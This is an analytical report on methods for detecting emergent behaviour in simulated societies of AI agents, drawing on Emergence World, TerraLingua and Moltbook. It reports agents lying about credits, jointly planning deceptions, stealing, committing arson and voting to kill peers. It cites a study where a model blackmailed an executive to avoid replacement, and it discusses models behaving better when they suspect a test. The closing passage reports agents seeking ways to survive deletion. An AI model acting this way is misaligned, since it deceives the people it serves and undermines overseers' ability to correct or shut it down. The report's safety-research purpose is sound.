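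One false alarm in the Gemini town involved an agent's complaint that another had stolen five credits and committed arson. The classifier called both accusations fabricated, but the records showed that they were true. It was given only one batch of 50 actions at a time, so the crimes may well have been in a different batch. A system that automatically punished flagged agents would have punished this one for reporting a crime. In the mixed town, the classifier also flagged four offers to pay for votes. These were false alarms because the offers were honest, though they may have been misconduct.

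The 11 experiments are hard to classify. Agents in the Claude town agreed to publish claims they knew to be false to measure how the others would react. One told another to "push the false claim" in a blog or billboard post. Akkil and colleagues set these flags aside because the agents had declared the experiments in advance. For a study of emergent behaviour, these flags may be the most interesting of the 81. An agent can lie about its balance by itself, but here several agents planned a deception together and justified it with rules their town had passed.

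Error rates also differed between towns, so an analyst can't correct the raw counts with a single factor. The Claude and mixed towns had almost the same number of flags, but the Claude town had 50% more verified deceptions. The flags weren't independent either. When an agent told the same lie to five others, the classifier flagged it five times. The classifier's perfect record in the Claude town is therefore based on only about six episodes, which produced all 29 flags.

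Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by model is slightly inconsistent. They attribute ten of the mixed town's 12 verified deceptions to Gemini-driven agents, but also say that all three flags on Grok-driven agents were verified, which would make 13.

### The lies nobody flagged

The audit began with the classifier's flags, so it measured false alarms but could not count missed cases. The team did confirm that the classifier had flagged every punch, theft and arson. But agents use a separate tool for each of these acts, which makes them far easier to recognise than a lie in conversation.

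The classifier probably missed some lies, for several reasons. It received at most 300 characters of each action's details, so it could miss a misleading omission in a longer text. When a call to the classifier failed, the program recorded all 50 actions in that batch as innocent. This happened to four batches in the Claude town, four in the Grok town and one in the Gemini town. The classifier also comes from the same family as the model in the Gemini town, and may share some of its blind spots.

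If even one in 1,000 of the unflagged actions was deceptive, the classifier missed about 70 lies, more than the 39 it correctly found. The towns' ranking for honesty could change if those lies were concentrated in one town.

Testers can estimate how many cases the classifier misses by adding known lies to a copy of the log and counting how many it flags. If it flagged 30 out of 40, its recall (the share of real cases it finds) would be 75% for lies of that kind. This test takes little effort, but it gives little evidence of how well the classifier detects forms of deception that the testers did not think to include.

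### Searching without a list

Newer tools let analysts explore transcripts without first choosing a list of behaviours. Anthropic described Clio, a tool for studying conversations with its Claude models, in late 2024. A model summarises each conversation, Clio groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. The research lab Transluce released Docent, a tool for studying the transcripts of AI agents, in 2025. A user can describe a behaviour in ordinary words, and a model searches the transcripts for examples.

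An analyst could apply the clustering method to a simulated town by summarising each agent's day and clustering the summaries. Ten agents over 15 days would give 150 summaries, which a person could read in an afternoon. If several agents had begun running experiments on their neighbours, their summaries might form a cluster that no tag list covered.

Clustering works best for behaviour that happens often. A deception that occurs once won't form a group, so the analyst should also read the summaries that are least like any others. But a summary may leave out the important part. For example, a model might describe the maker of FoodWarning1 as an agent that shared information about food.

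Searching avoids that problem if it uses the original log, but the analyst has to think of the right question. A search for violence would miss FoodWarning1, which a search for lies about food would probably find. Vaguer questions, such as "What did this agent do that its situation doesn't explain?", find more kinds of behaviour but also produce more false alarms.

Group behaviour is harder to detect with either method if each agent's transcript is analysed separately. For example, if one agent tells others to avoid the south and another quietly collects the food there, neither transcript looks suspicious alone. The analyst can use interaction chains or shared artifacts to decide which agents' logs to combine before summarising or searching them.

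*TerraLingua* proposes a team of observer agents that suggest hypotheses, refine their criteria and follow new patterns as they appear. This could find more than checking against a fixed list. But if the observers change their criteria during the analysis, counts from early and late runs won't be comparable, so this approach is best kept to pilot runs.

### Choosing what people read

People still have to check the models, and they can read only a small part of a long run. Reviewers can read the highest scores and the flagged actions to see how many of the flags were correct, but they also need to read a random sample of everything else to learn what the models missed.

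Plain random sampling is inefficient when the behaviour is rare. If a reviewer read 1,000 unflagged actions from the five towns and found no lies, the rest could still contain up to about 210, at 95% confidence. Sampling more heavily from the places where lies can occur works better. Suppose 30,000 of the unflagged actions were messages, posts or diary entries. If a reviewer read 300 of these and found three lies, the estimate would be 300 missed lies, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 870. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the classifier had missed more lies than it found.

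Short stretches of the log are more useful than single actions for reviewing events that involve many agents. TerraLingua's published examples of the conflict over the command hub span 187 of 3,000 steps. Ten random stretches of 20 steps would have about an even chance of including some of that period. With 20 agents, they would take around 33 hours to read at 30 seconds per decision. Reviewers should also be able to search the rest of the log, because otherwise they can't check an accusation of theft when the alleged theft happened the day before.

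Reviewers should not know which passages the model flagged or which version of the world each passage came from, since either could influence their judgement. A second model from a different company can help choose which passages at least two people should read. A passage on which the two models disagree about whether an agent lied is probably a better use of a person's time than one on which they agree. The sample should still include some passages on which they agree, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

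## Telling emergence from chance, design and imitation

Careful reviewers can establish what a group of agents did, but not why. If ten agents in a simulated town start paying a tax, they may have worked out the arrangement together. They may also have arrived at it by luck, responded to something in their prompts, or imitated a story the model learned in training. A person may have told one of them to propose it, or the agents may have suspected a test and behaved accordingly. Researchers need baselines that change one thing at a time to separate these explanations.

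### Chance

Deepak Akkil, who built the worlds in Emergence World, told Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that agents tend to hug others within an hour of being hugged, and that crimes cascade in the same way. If hugs do spread like this, they would be a good example of emergence, since the agents have no rule to pass on a hug. Hugs could also cluster because agents meet at the same party, and because all agents are urged in their prompts to hug, kiss and flirt.

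A shuffle test can help separate these explanations. The analyst keeps the time and place of every hug but picks the recipient at random from the agents who were present. Suppose the real recipients then hugged a third agent within an hour 30% of the time. If the randomly chosen agents did so 28% of the time, being at the party explains nearly all the effect. If they did so only 10% of the time, receiving the hug probably mattered. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times shows how much the figure varies by chance. If only four shuffled logs reached 30%, the p-value would be about 0.005.

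Shuffling times takes more care than shuffling partners. Moving each agent's hugs to random hours removes the log's daily rhythm as well as any cascades, so agents who all go out in the afternoon would seem to be copying one another. Shifting each agent's record by a random number of whole days avoids this, but it still breaks up one-off events such as parties.

A shuffle uses only one log, so it can't show whether another run would go the same way. This limitation affects a central claim about Emergence World, where Akkil and colleagues argue that agents pick up norms from their neighbours. Part of their evidence is that Claude-driven agents committed no violence, theft or arson in their own town but did in the mixed one. The mixed-town figure is three such acts in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Another run might easily have had none.

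The evidence for Grok looks stronger. Its agents broke these rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. At the higher rate, their 2,277 actions in the mixed town would have included about 105 violations, but there were only ten. If each action were independent, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But an agent that has just been punched may punch back, so one quarrel can produce dozens of violations. A claim about towns therefore needs to be tested across independent runs, and the published comparison has only one run of each kind. Akkil and colleagues describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims.

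### What silence proves

Repeated runs also limit what researchers can conclude when a behaviour does not appear. If it occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing nothing, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The formula is valid only if the observer notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the observer catches only 75% of the runs that contain it, the correct limit is the formula's result divided by 0.75.

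| Runs without the behaviour | Highest compatible rate, perfect observer | Highest compatible rate, 75% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No limit |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 13% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.3% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many runs. Adding agents to a town doesn't lower the limit, because agents in the same town share a history. A town of 20 agents would still count as one run, as a town of ten does.

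The published run of the Claude town contained no violence, theft or arson. That one run is compatible with such crimes occurring in up to 95% of runs. The team ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcome, but even three runs without any such crimes would only lower that limit to 63%.

The limit also applies only to the conditions in those runs. If the behaviour does not appear in a hundred runs with one model and one set of prompts, that does not establish the same limit for another model, or for the same model after someone adds a tool. Runs that all start from one saved state are even narrower evidence, because they share everything that happened before that point.

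### Many copies giving the same answer

The prompt told agents to weigh pros and cons and not simply vote for everything, so its wording doesn't obviously explain the Claude town's 98% approval rate. But ten copies of one model may have reached the same view separately.

A team could test this with only 580 model calls by showing each of the 58 proposals to ten fresh copies of the model, each with one agent's role but no memories, messages or comments from others. If the fresh copies also approved 98% of the time, interaction would not be needed to explain the result. If they approved 60% of the time, something that happened in the town probably raised the figure.

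Even then, a high solo approval rate wouldn't rule out negotiation, since agents may have settled their disagreements before submitting the final text. Showing the earliest drafts to the fresh copies would help check this.

An agent alone in a town can't hug or rob anyone, so finding no robberies there would prove nothing. A better control than isolating agents is to give each one recorded messages and actions from a different run. The agent then receives about as much social activity as before, but nobody responds to what it does. Behaviour that depends on an exchange should weaken, while habits triggered by social text alone should remain.

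### Removing one channel

INERT, the version of TerraLingua in which agents can make artifacts but never perceive them, is a more limited baseline. Agents can still send messages, give and steal energy, and have children, so comparing INERT with CORE tests the effect of shared artifacts, not of interaction as a whole.

Some patterns weakened without that channel. In INERT, the model observer's tags for collective memory averaged 0.547 per community and those for division of labour 0.213, both the lowest of any condition. Altruism fell to 0.31 tags per agent. But tags for cultural norms were more common in INERT than in any other condition, at 0.63 per community. *TerraLingua* concludes that agents can pass on norms by talking, and suggests that such norms don't last. The norm tags, if accurate, support the first claim. To test the second, an analyst would have to follow particular norms and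 time how long agents kept to them.

The INERT figure for collective memory, 0.547, also serves as a baseline for the tag, because INERT agents had no shared documents to consult. Only the amount by which CORE exceeds this baseline can be evidence for memory based on artifacts.

Removing a channel usually changes something else too. INERT agents had less text to read, and the team thinks this reduced cognitive demand is probably why their populations lasted longest. The shorter prompt might also have changed how they behaved. A closer control would show agents artifacts from another run, matched for number and length, so that they had just as much to read but none of it came from their own group.

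A team could find out which channel matters by switching messages, energy transfers and artifacts on or off independently. Three channels give eight combinations, and five runs of each would make 40 runs, the same total as for TerraLingua's eight versions. The runs would also show whether one channel can replace another. For example, norms might persist when either messages or artifacts are removed but disappear when both are.

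### Tools, roles and rules

All five towns in Emergence World had the same tools, roles and rules, so the design alone can't explain why the towns turned out differently. But the design could explain why agents committed crimes at all. Every prompt lists punching as a way to gain influence and names the tool for stealing credits, with a warning that theft is "not recommended", illegal and risky, and may damage relationships "if you get caught". The intelligence specialist's role also includes the instruction "Take what you can".

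The company offers a different explanation. According to a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), agents running for long periods go beyond following static rules and begin "exploring the boundaries of their environments". Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

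The idea that agents need weeks to become criminal fits the Grok town poorly. Fortune reports that its agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. The Claude town recorded no crimes of this kind in 15 days. Time may still matter in the other towns, but a simpler explanation for Grok's early violence is that the model readily used the tools in its prompt.

A team could test this directly by changing the design. It could first delete punching from the list of ways to gain influence but leave the punching tool in place. If punches almost disappeared across repeated runs, the agents had mainly been following a hint. The team could then keep influence as the goal but remove the tool. If agents found another way to hurt rivals, such as voting to delete them or organising a refusal to share credits, this would be much better evidence of emergence, because the designers had not supplied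 that method as an attack.

Testing whether a role explains an agent's behaviour also requires changing one thing at a time. Akkil and colleagues report that the risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. They take this as a sign that the model matters more than the role. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed-model town and the Grok figure from the all-Grok town, so the other agents differed too. Putting Grok in that role in the mixed-model town, with the other agents unchanged, would be a fairer comparison.

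Design can also explain admirable behaviour. On day 12 of the mixed run, an agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls in the town. The analysis cited four earlier papers by residents and made four predictions with probabilities. Lovely also placed 47 bricks to build a monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues present the cited papers, by Lovely and Kade, as a self-organised research programme.

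The prompts had suggested much of this behaviour. Every agent's prompt describes scientific exploration as the "richest calling" in the town. Kade's role is to "bet publicly on predictions" and blog about the results, while Lovely's is to preserve shared history and act as the town's memory. But the agents chose the topic, the statistics and the form of the monument, and they built on each other's papers. Those details are better candidates for emergence than the fact that the agents did research or made memorials.

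The same applies to the planned deceptions in the Claude town. The agent scientist is assigned to design social experiments, and the behaviour analyst to run trust tests and "spread strategic information". To find out whether the group would have invented such experiments unprompted, a team would have to replace both roles and rerun the simulation.

### Stories in the training data

Agents may also reproduce patterns that their model learned from human writing. van Duijn and colleagues warn of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval". Their example is Project Sid, which placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Some agents became farmers, miners or guards, followed collective rules such as taxation, and spread religious ideas between settlements. Nobody scripted these interactions, but human writing contains many descriptions of farmers, taxes and religions.

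Researchers could check for imitation by replacing "farmer", "tax" and "village" with invented words while keeping the rules and rewards the same. If specialised roles still appeared, they would depend less on familiar vocabulary. The test is imperfect because a capable model may recognise a farming village under any name, and a weaker one may fail simply because it handles the new words poorly.

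A more demanding test is to invert the setting. In TerraLingua, agents often propose schemes for sharing energy, as characters in a story about cooperation would. A team could change the rules so that receiving energy shortens an agent's life, then let agents see the consequences. Agents that kept setting up sharing hubs long after the harm was clear would probably be imitating familiar stories, while a norm against gifts would be a response to their world.

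Retrieval is easier to rule out when the outcome is arbitrary. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss experiments based on the naming game, in which agents repeatedly try to agree on a name through local interactions. Populations using Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 settled on shared conventions. A model may have learned in training that groups form conventions, but it can't infer from that which of several equally good names its own group will choose.

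An agent might still prefer one name, which is why testing agents alone matters here too. The naming-game studies found that strong collective biases could develop even when individual agents appeared unbiased, and that small, committed minorities could overturn an established convention. Both findings are better evidence of group-level behaviour than a simulated village with a tax, though they come from a much simpler world.

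Imitation and emergence can occur together. One agent might take the idea of a tax from its training, and the group might then negotiate a rate, punish evaders and abandon the tax after a famine. Whether a behaviour was imitated or emerged may matter little for safety, since a theft copied from a crime novel still leaves the victim without credits. But it does affect prediction, because behaviour copied from a familiar story may appear in almost any setting that resembles the story, while behaviour that depends on a particular history may be much rarer.

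### Human steering on Moltbook

In a closed simulation, researchers usually know which instructions came from people, but on Moltbook they don't. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some operators direct their agents closely, while others leave them considerable freedom. The paper compares the agents to programmable personas and warns that harmful posts don't necessarily reflect an agent's own intent.

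People could also bypass the agents. Moltbook's database was left unsecured, and the news site 404 Media reported that this let people post as any agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Agreement among a thousand accounts might therefore have come from one person running a script.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human prompting from autonomous posting by looking at when accounts posted. Agents on the site typically wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, check for new posts and decide whether to write something. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

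CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over 14 days, but the analysis included only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while the other 29.9% fell in between.

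Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. None of them began with a clearly autonomous account.

| Theme | Earliest account or likely source | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular posting | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean religion | Irregular posting | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular posting | 2.5-fold |
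| Hostility to humans | In between (CoV of 0.88) | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | The site's own suggestions to agents | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclear | 1.6-fold |

The "my human" posts show a shared response to a prompt. Moltbook gives agents a file of instructions that includes a suggestion to share something they had helped "your human" with. Thousands of agents could therefore start writing "my human" without reading one another's posts.

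The evidence for the other themes is suggestive but depends on the timing method, which has several problems. One is that it could miss many agents that act without human help. Suppose such an agent wakes every four hours and posts at a random half of those times. The expected coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which falls between Li's thresholds. The agent would have to post at least 75% of the times it wakes for its expected CoV to be 0.5 or less.

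Outages can raise the CoV further. A security breach forced the site offline, leaving a gap of 44 hours according to Li. An agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours, with 20 normal gaps and one of 44 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.4. It would be classed as human-influenced if the calculation included the outage.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because a person can write a manifesto into an agent's instructions and have the agent post on schedule. Li found no significant association between timing and crude markers of content such as promotional language, and acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous to test the method on.

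Li relies mainly on the shutdown for validation. The restart reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li interprets as people returning first. But Li also writes that regularly timed agents resumed posting before their human operators because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the first account. The reported times of the shutdown and restart are also almost 68 hours apart, not 44.

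The fall in themes after the restart is also hard to interpret, because the site's population and activity changed. Hostile posts may have disappeared because people stopped prompting them, or because the agents that wrote them never reconnected. Li's results give good reason to doubt that Moltbook's famous themes arose spontaneously, but they don't establish what share of the site was human-driven.

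Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A measure of joint activity would have flagged them as a tightly coordinated group of agents, but Li suspects that a single operator ran them all. However, the comments were unusually varied, which could also fit several operators or a script with many templates.

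*MoltNet* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It followed about 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. Their writing also matched their stated personas less closely as they interacted more. We wouldn't expect this drift from a fixed persona file alone, so the agents may have been responding to the site. But the agents' operators could see the upvotes too, and might have prompted popular agents more often or changed their instructions.

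Future platforms could avoid much of this guesswork by recording whether a person prompted each post and keeping every version of an agent's instructions. Without such records, an analyst should treat Moltbook as a society of both people and agents.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this ability has become more common since the previous year's report.

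Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It did so 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it said it was in an evaluation. The model formed these beliefs itself, so something else about those runs might have affected both belief and behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues addressed this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and found causal evidence that awareness of a test reduces covert rule-breaking.

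All this concerns single models in short scenarios. In a simulated town, suspicion could have the opposite effect, since an agent that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in arson. Emergence World's agents hardly need to guess, because their prompts tell them that they are AI agents in an "agent civilization" and name the model that powers them. The low crime in one town and the high crime in another could both partly reflect how each model behaves in what looks like a game.

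A team can test whether agents behave differently when they think the stakes aren't real by varying what it tells them. It could tell agents in one set of runs that the town is a simulation, leave the matter open in a second, and use the style and routine detail of an ordinary workplace in a third. If theft rates differed greatly between the sets, the team should be cautious about using any one of them to predict behaviour in real use. It should also search the agents' reasoning for words such as "test" and "simulation", although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

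During a long run, one agent's suspicion that nothing in the town has real consequences can spread to others. If the agent posts a note saying so, every agent that reads it may change its behaviour. An analyst who sees a sudden crime wave would then need to check whether it followed from a conflict or from the note.

### Searching many measures

Comparing many measures carries the same risk of false alarms as trying many coding schemes, even if every baseline is well designed. TerraLingua has 20 event and behaviour tags for individual agents and seven other versions of the world to compare with CORE, which allows 140 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, a team would expect seven false positives if no version differed from CORE.

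The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which here would require a p-value below about 0.0004. But there are only 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. A test that compares the real division with all the others can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. With this test, no difference between two conditions with five runs each could pass the correction, however large.

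A second set of runs is more practical. The team uses the first set to find candidates, then writes down a few specific predictions, such as "aggression is higher in ABUNDANCE than in CORE", before starting the second. With three predictions, each needs a p-value below about 0.017. Five new runs per condition can be enough, because the smallest possible p-value for a prediction with a stated direction is then 1/252, or 0.004.

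The second set has to start from the beginning with new seeds, and its p-values can't use data from the first. The team should also expect smaller differences the second time, because it chose the most striking results out of 140, and some of them were probably striking partly by luck.

### The dispute over validation

Controls can show that a pattern arose from interaction inside a simulation, but not that it would occur anywhere else, which is the subject of a wider dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed studies that simulate societies with language-model agents. They found that many relied only on whether the behaviour seemed believable, and that even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that a model matched the system it was meant to represent. They also argue that language models may make old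 problems worse, because researchers can't see clearly which mechanism inside the models produced a result.

La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many systems described as multi-agent lack features that researchers in the field have long considered basic, such as autonomy, genuine social interaction and a structured environment. They list measuring emergent behaviour as one of four areas where the work falls short. In their view, putting several chatbots in a conversation isn't enough to justify describing them as a society of agents.

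Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They accept that results so far have been limited and identify five problems: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, unhuman ways of reaching humanlike answers, and poor generalisation to new situations. But they think these problems are tractable and that simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. van Duijn and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers use simulations to generate hypotheses and run pre-tests, not to replace field experiments.

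The two sides disagree more about how much the evidence can improve than about the present evidence. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that the approach will lead to rigorous social science, while Anthis and colleagues expect better models and repeated comparison with human data to improve it. Both focus mainly on simulations of people.

A safety team usually wants to predict the behaviour of AI agents, so its simulated agents don't have to resemble humans. This removes one major difficulty, because the team can simulate the same model, prompts and tools that it plans to deploy. But the criticism about validation still applies, because the simulated customers, rivals and rewards may differ from the real ones, and so may the agents' beliefs about the stakes. To check, the team could list the patterns it finds in the simulation, then look for them in the logs of a small, closely supervised deployment.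 It should also record any patterns that appear only in the deployment.

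## What long runs have found

Emergence World's 15-day study is a good test of these ideas because Akkil and colleagues released their prompts, logs and detailed counts. The five towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions but used different language models, and they ended very differently.

### How the five towns ended

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Verified deceptions | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts |
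|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 12 | 15 | 360 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A recorded crime is a punch, theft or arson that succeeded. The crime totals come from a post by Akkil and colleagues on the company's website, and the other figures come from their paper.

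On the first day, agents in the Claude town approved 12 measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Nobody died or committed a crime, yet this town had the most verified deception. In all 18 lies, an agent claimed to have run out of credits when the town's records showed that it still had some.

The Gemini town also kept all ten agents, but its crime count climbed almost steadily and was still rising when the run ended. Its agents talked a lot and built up elaborate stories with no basis in the town's records. Akkil and colleagues call this "shared hallucination".

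In the Grok town, an agent threw the first punch within hours of the start, and the victim hit back within a minute. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within about four days. Agents in Emergence World die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so the punches killed nobody directly. Thefts may have contributed to the deaths, because agents need credits to recharge, but the published counts don't show how many deaths followed a theft.

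GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they failed to take the actions they needed to survive and all died within seven days. They cast no votes, and Gizmodo reports that they made only two proposals. The mixed town lost seven agents but was the busiest of the five. At least three agents visited each of its buildings, and its agents gave one another credits at about three times the rate of agents in the Gemini town.

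Totals can mislead when some towns last much longer than others. The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but both averaged about 46 a day while their agents were alive. The evidence that the Claude town's agents were the most dishonest is weak. They averaged 1.2 verified deceptions a day, compared with 1 in the Grok town, and their deceptions came from only a few episodes.

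These figures come from one representative run per town, using cheaper models, so the table doesn't rank the companies' best systems. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes it as a startup that mainly develops and researches AI agents. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that it helps small businesses build AI applications. In its post, the company concludes that future autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures". This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason for independent teams to rerun the simulations.

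### Why the mixed town has two crime counts

The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town, the total for its ten agents: 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons. The company's post gives 352, which IFLScience repeated. Akkil and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their paper also gives a figure of 600, which is the raw output of the model that classified every action. It includes deception, failed attempts and cases where an agent only mentioned a crime.

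The counting rules may have varied. One part of the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora, an agent driven by Gemini, and another attributes 56. If the higher figure comes from counting each fire twice, doing the same for every arson would raise the town's total from 237 to 292, still 60 short of 352. The definition of a crime also leaves out threats, but one of the three violations the paper counts against Kade was a threat. The totals of 237 and 352 may also come from different runs.

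Since the published figures don't resolve this, 352 is the safest figure for comparing the mixed town with the other towns, because their totals come from the same post. The figure of 237 is better for comparing agents within the mixed town.

The two accounts also explain the end of the crime wave differently. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. In the post, they say the count levelled off after 8 April, "when 7 of the agents died". Fewer living agents would commit fewer crimes even if the survivors were no more restrained than before. Flora and another Gemini-driven agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, so losing either could have made the count level off.

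Mira may have been one of the agents that died. The post describes an agent of that name casting the deciding vote for its own removal, which it called in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The post doesn't name the town, but if the case comes from one of the published runs, it must be from the mixed town or the Grok town, because no agents died in two of the others and none voted in the GPT-5-mini town.

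The date of the levelling-off is also uncertain. The classifier's raw total for the mixed town rose from 410 on 8 April to 597 on 12 April, and almost stopped rising only after that.

### Which agents broke the rules

Akkil and colleagues compare how often each model's agents broke the rules in the two kinds of town, as a share of all their actions:

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
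| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The paper attributes the fall for Grok to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but elsewhere praises the two Claude-driven agents for keeping up their research among a "high-violation majority". The town can't have had both, and the figures for individual agents support the first description, since only Flora and Mira broke the rules in more than 2% of their actions.

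Those figures also weaken Akkil and colleagues' claim that violations depend on the model and not the role. Gemini drove three agents in the mixed town, and their violation rates were 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. Anchor had the lowest rate even though it was the conflict mediator, whose role description recommends "physical confrontations". Blackbox, one of Grok's three agents, committed nine of their ten violations. With so few agents per model, one or two of them can largely determine a model's average.

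Kade's three violations, the only ones by a Claude-driven agent, all came from one dispute. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role took 1,826 actions without a violation. But at the mixed town's rate of three in 4,122 actions, it would be expected to commit only 1.3 violations and would have about a 26% chance of committing none. The dispute clearly shows one agent responding to another, but comparing the two Kades gives much weaker evidence that sharing a town with other models makes a Claude-driven agent more likely to break the rules.

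### What the proposed measures would have shown

Akkil and colleagues didn't calculate novelty, chain length or agents per event for any of the towns, but the GPT-5-mini town would probably have scored low on all three. Its agents wrote 12 public posts and declared only one of the 90 possible relationships towards one another. A team that used the three measures to decide which log to read first would probably have left this one until last. A daily count of living agents would have been a better warning that all of them were dying.

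The false pleas for credits would also have scored low. One agent asks for a credit and another may send one, so the chain has at most two events, with two agents in each. After the first few pleas, the novelty score would be close to zero. If the agent made the same plea to five others, the analyst might record one event with six participants, but an honest plea to five agents would look the same.

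The published extract from the Grok town's first day has five violent or criminal events:

1. Blackbox punches Anchor.
2. Anchor punches Blackbox.
3. Flora threatens Anchor.
4. Flora steals Anchor's credits.
5. Anchor threatens Flora.

The first two events form one chain and the last three probably form another, so the mean chain length is 2.5. Every event involves two agents, and no new type of event appears after the theft. The invented log in which agents share food and agree on a rota has a mean chain length of 4 and one event involving three agents. By both measures, sharing food looks more complex than the start of a collapse. Akkil and colleagues say the same cycle of punches, threats and thefts continued for the whole run, so novelty would probably have fallen as the town collapsed.

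Harmless activity could have scored much higher. Passing a law in the Claude town took a proposer and six other votes, so it could count as an event with seven agents. In the mixed town, agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing, and wrote a welcome protocol, a law about preserving the town's history and a public letter to the newcomer.

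This episode was unusual, involved several agents and led to a long series of related events, so it would probably have scored high on all three measures. Its main harm seems to have been wasted effort. Akkil and colleagues count the invention of Lux among the town's verified misinformation, although some agents may simply have trusted the incorrect record. The measures detect complexity, and the most complex behaviour in these towns was often not the most harmful.

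### A second run with newer models

Emergence AI released the results of a follow-up, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. According to Qubit, it started on 29 June with eight towns and the same ten agent profiles in each. Seven towns each used a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mixture. Barkley reports that the simulation lasted 16 days but counts seven towns, perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

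The researchers left the agents alone for the first few days and then staged three attacks. On day 4 they began a phishing campaign that offered free credits. On day 10 they issued a false notice that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. On day 13 they introduced a tool that let agents read one another's private diaries, and said openly that it came from a break-in.

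Qubit reports that agents recognised a phishing attempt as fraud and fell for it anyway. In another case, according to Barkley, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. They also looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment.

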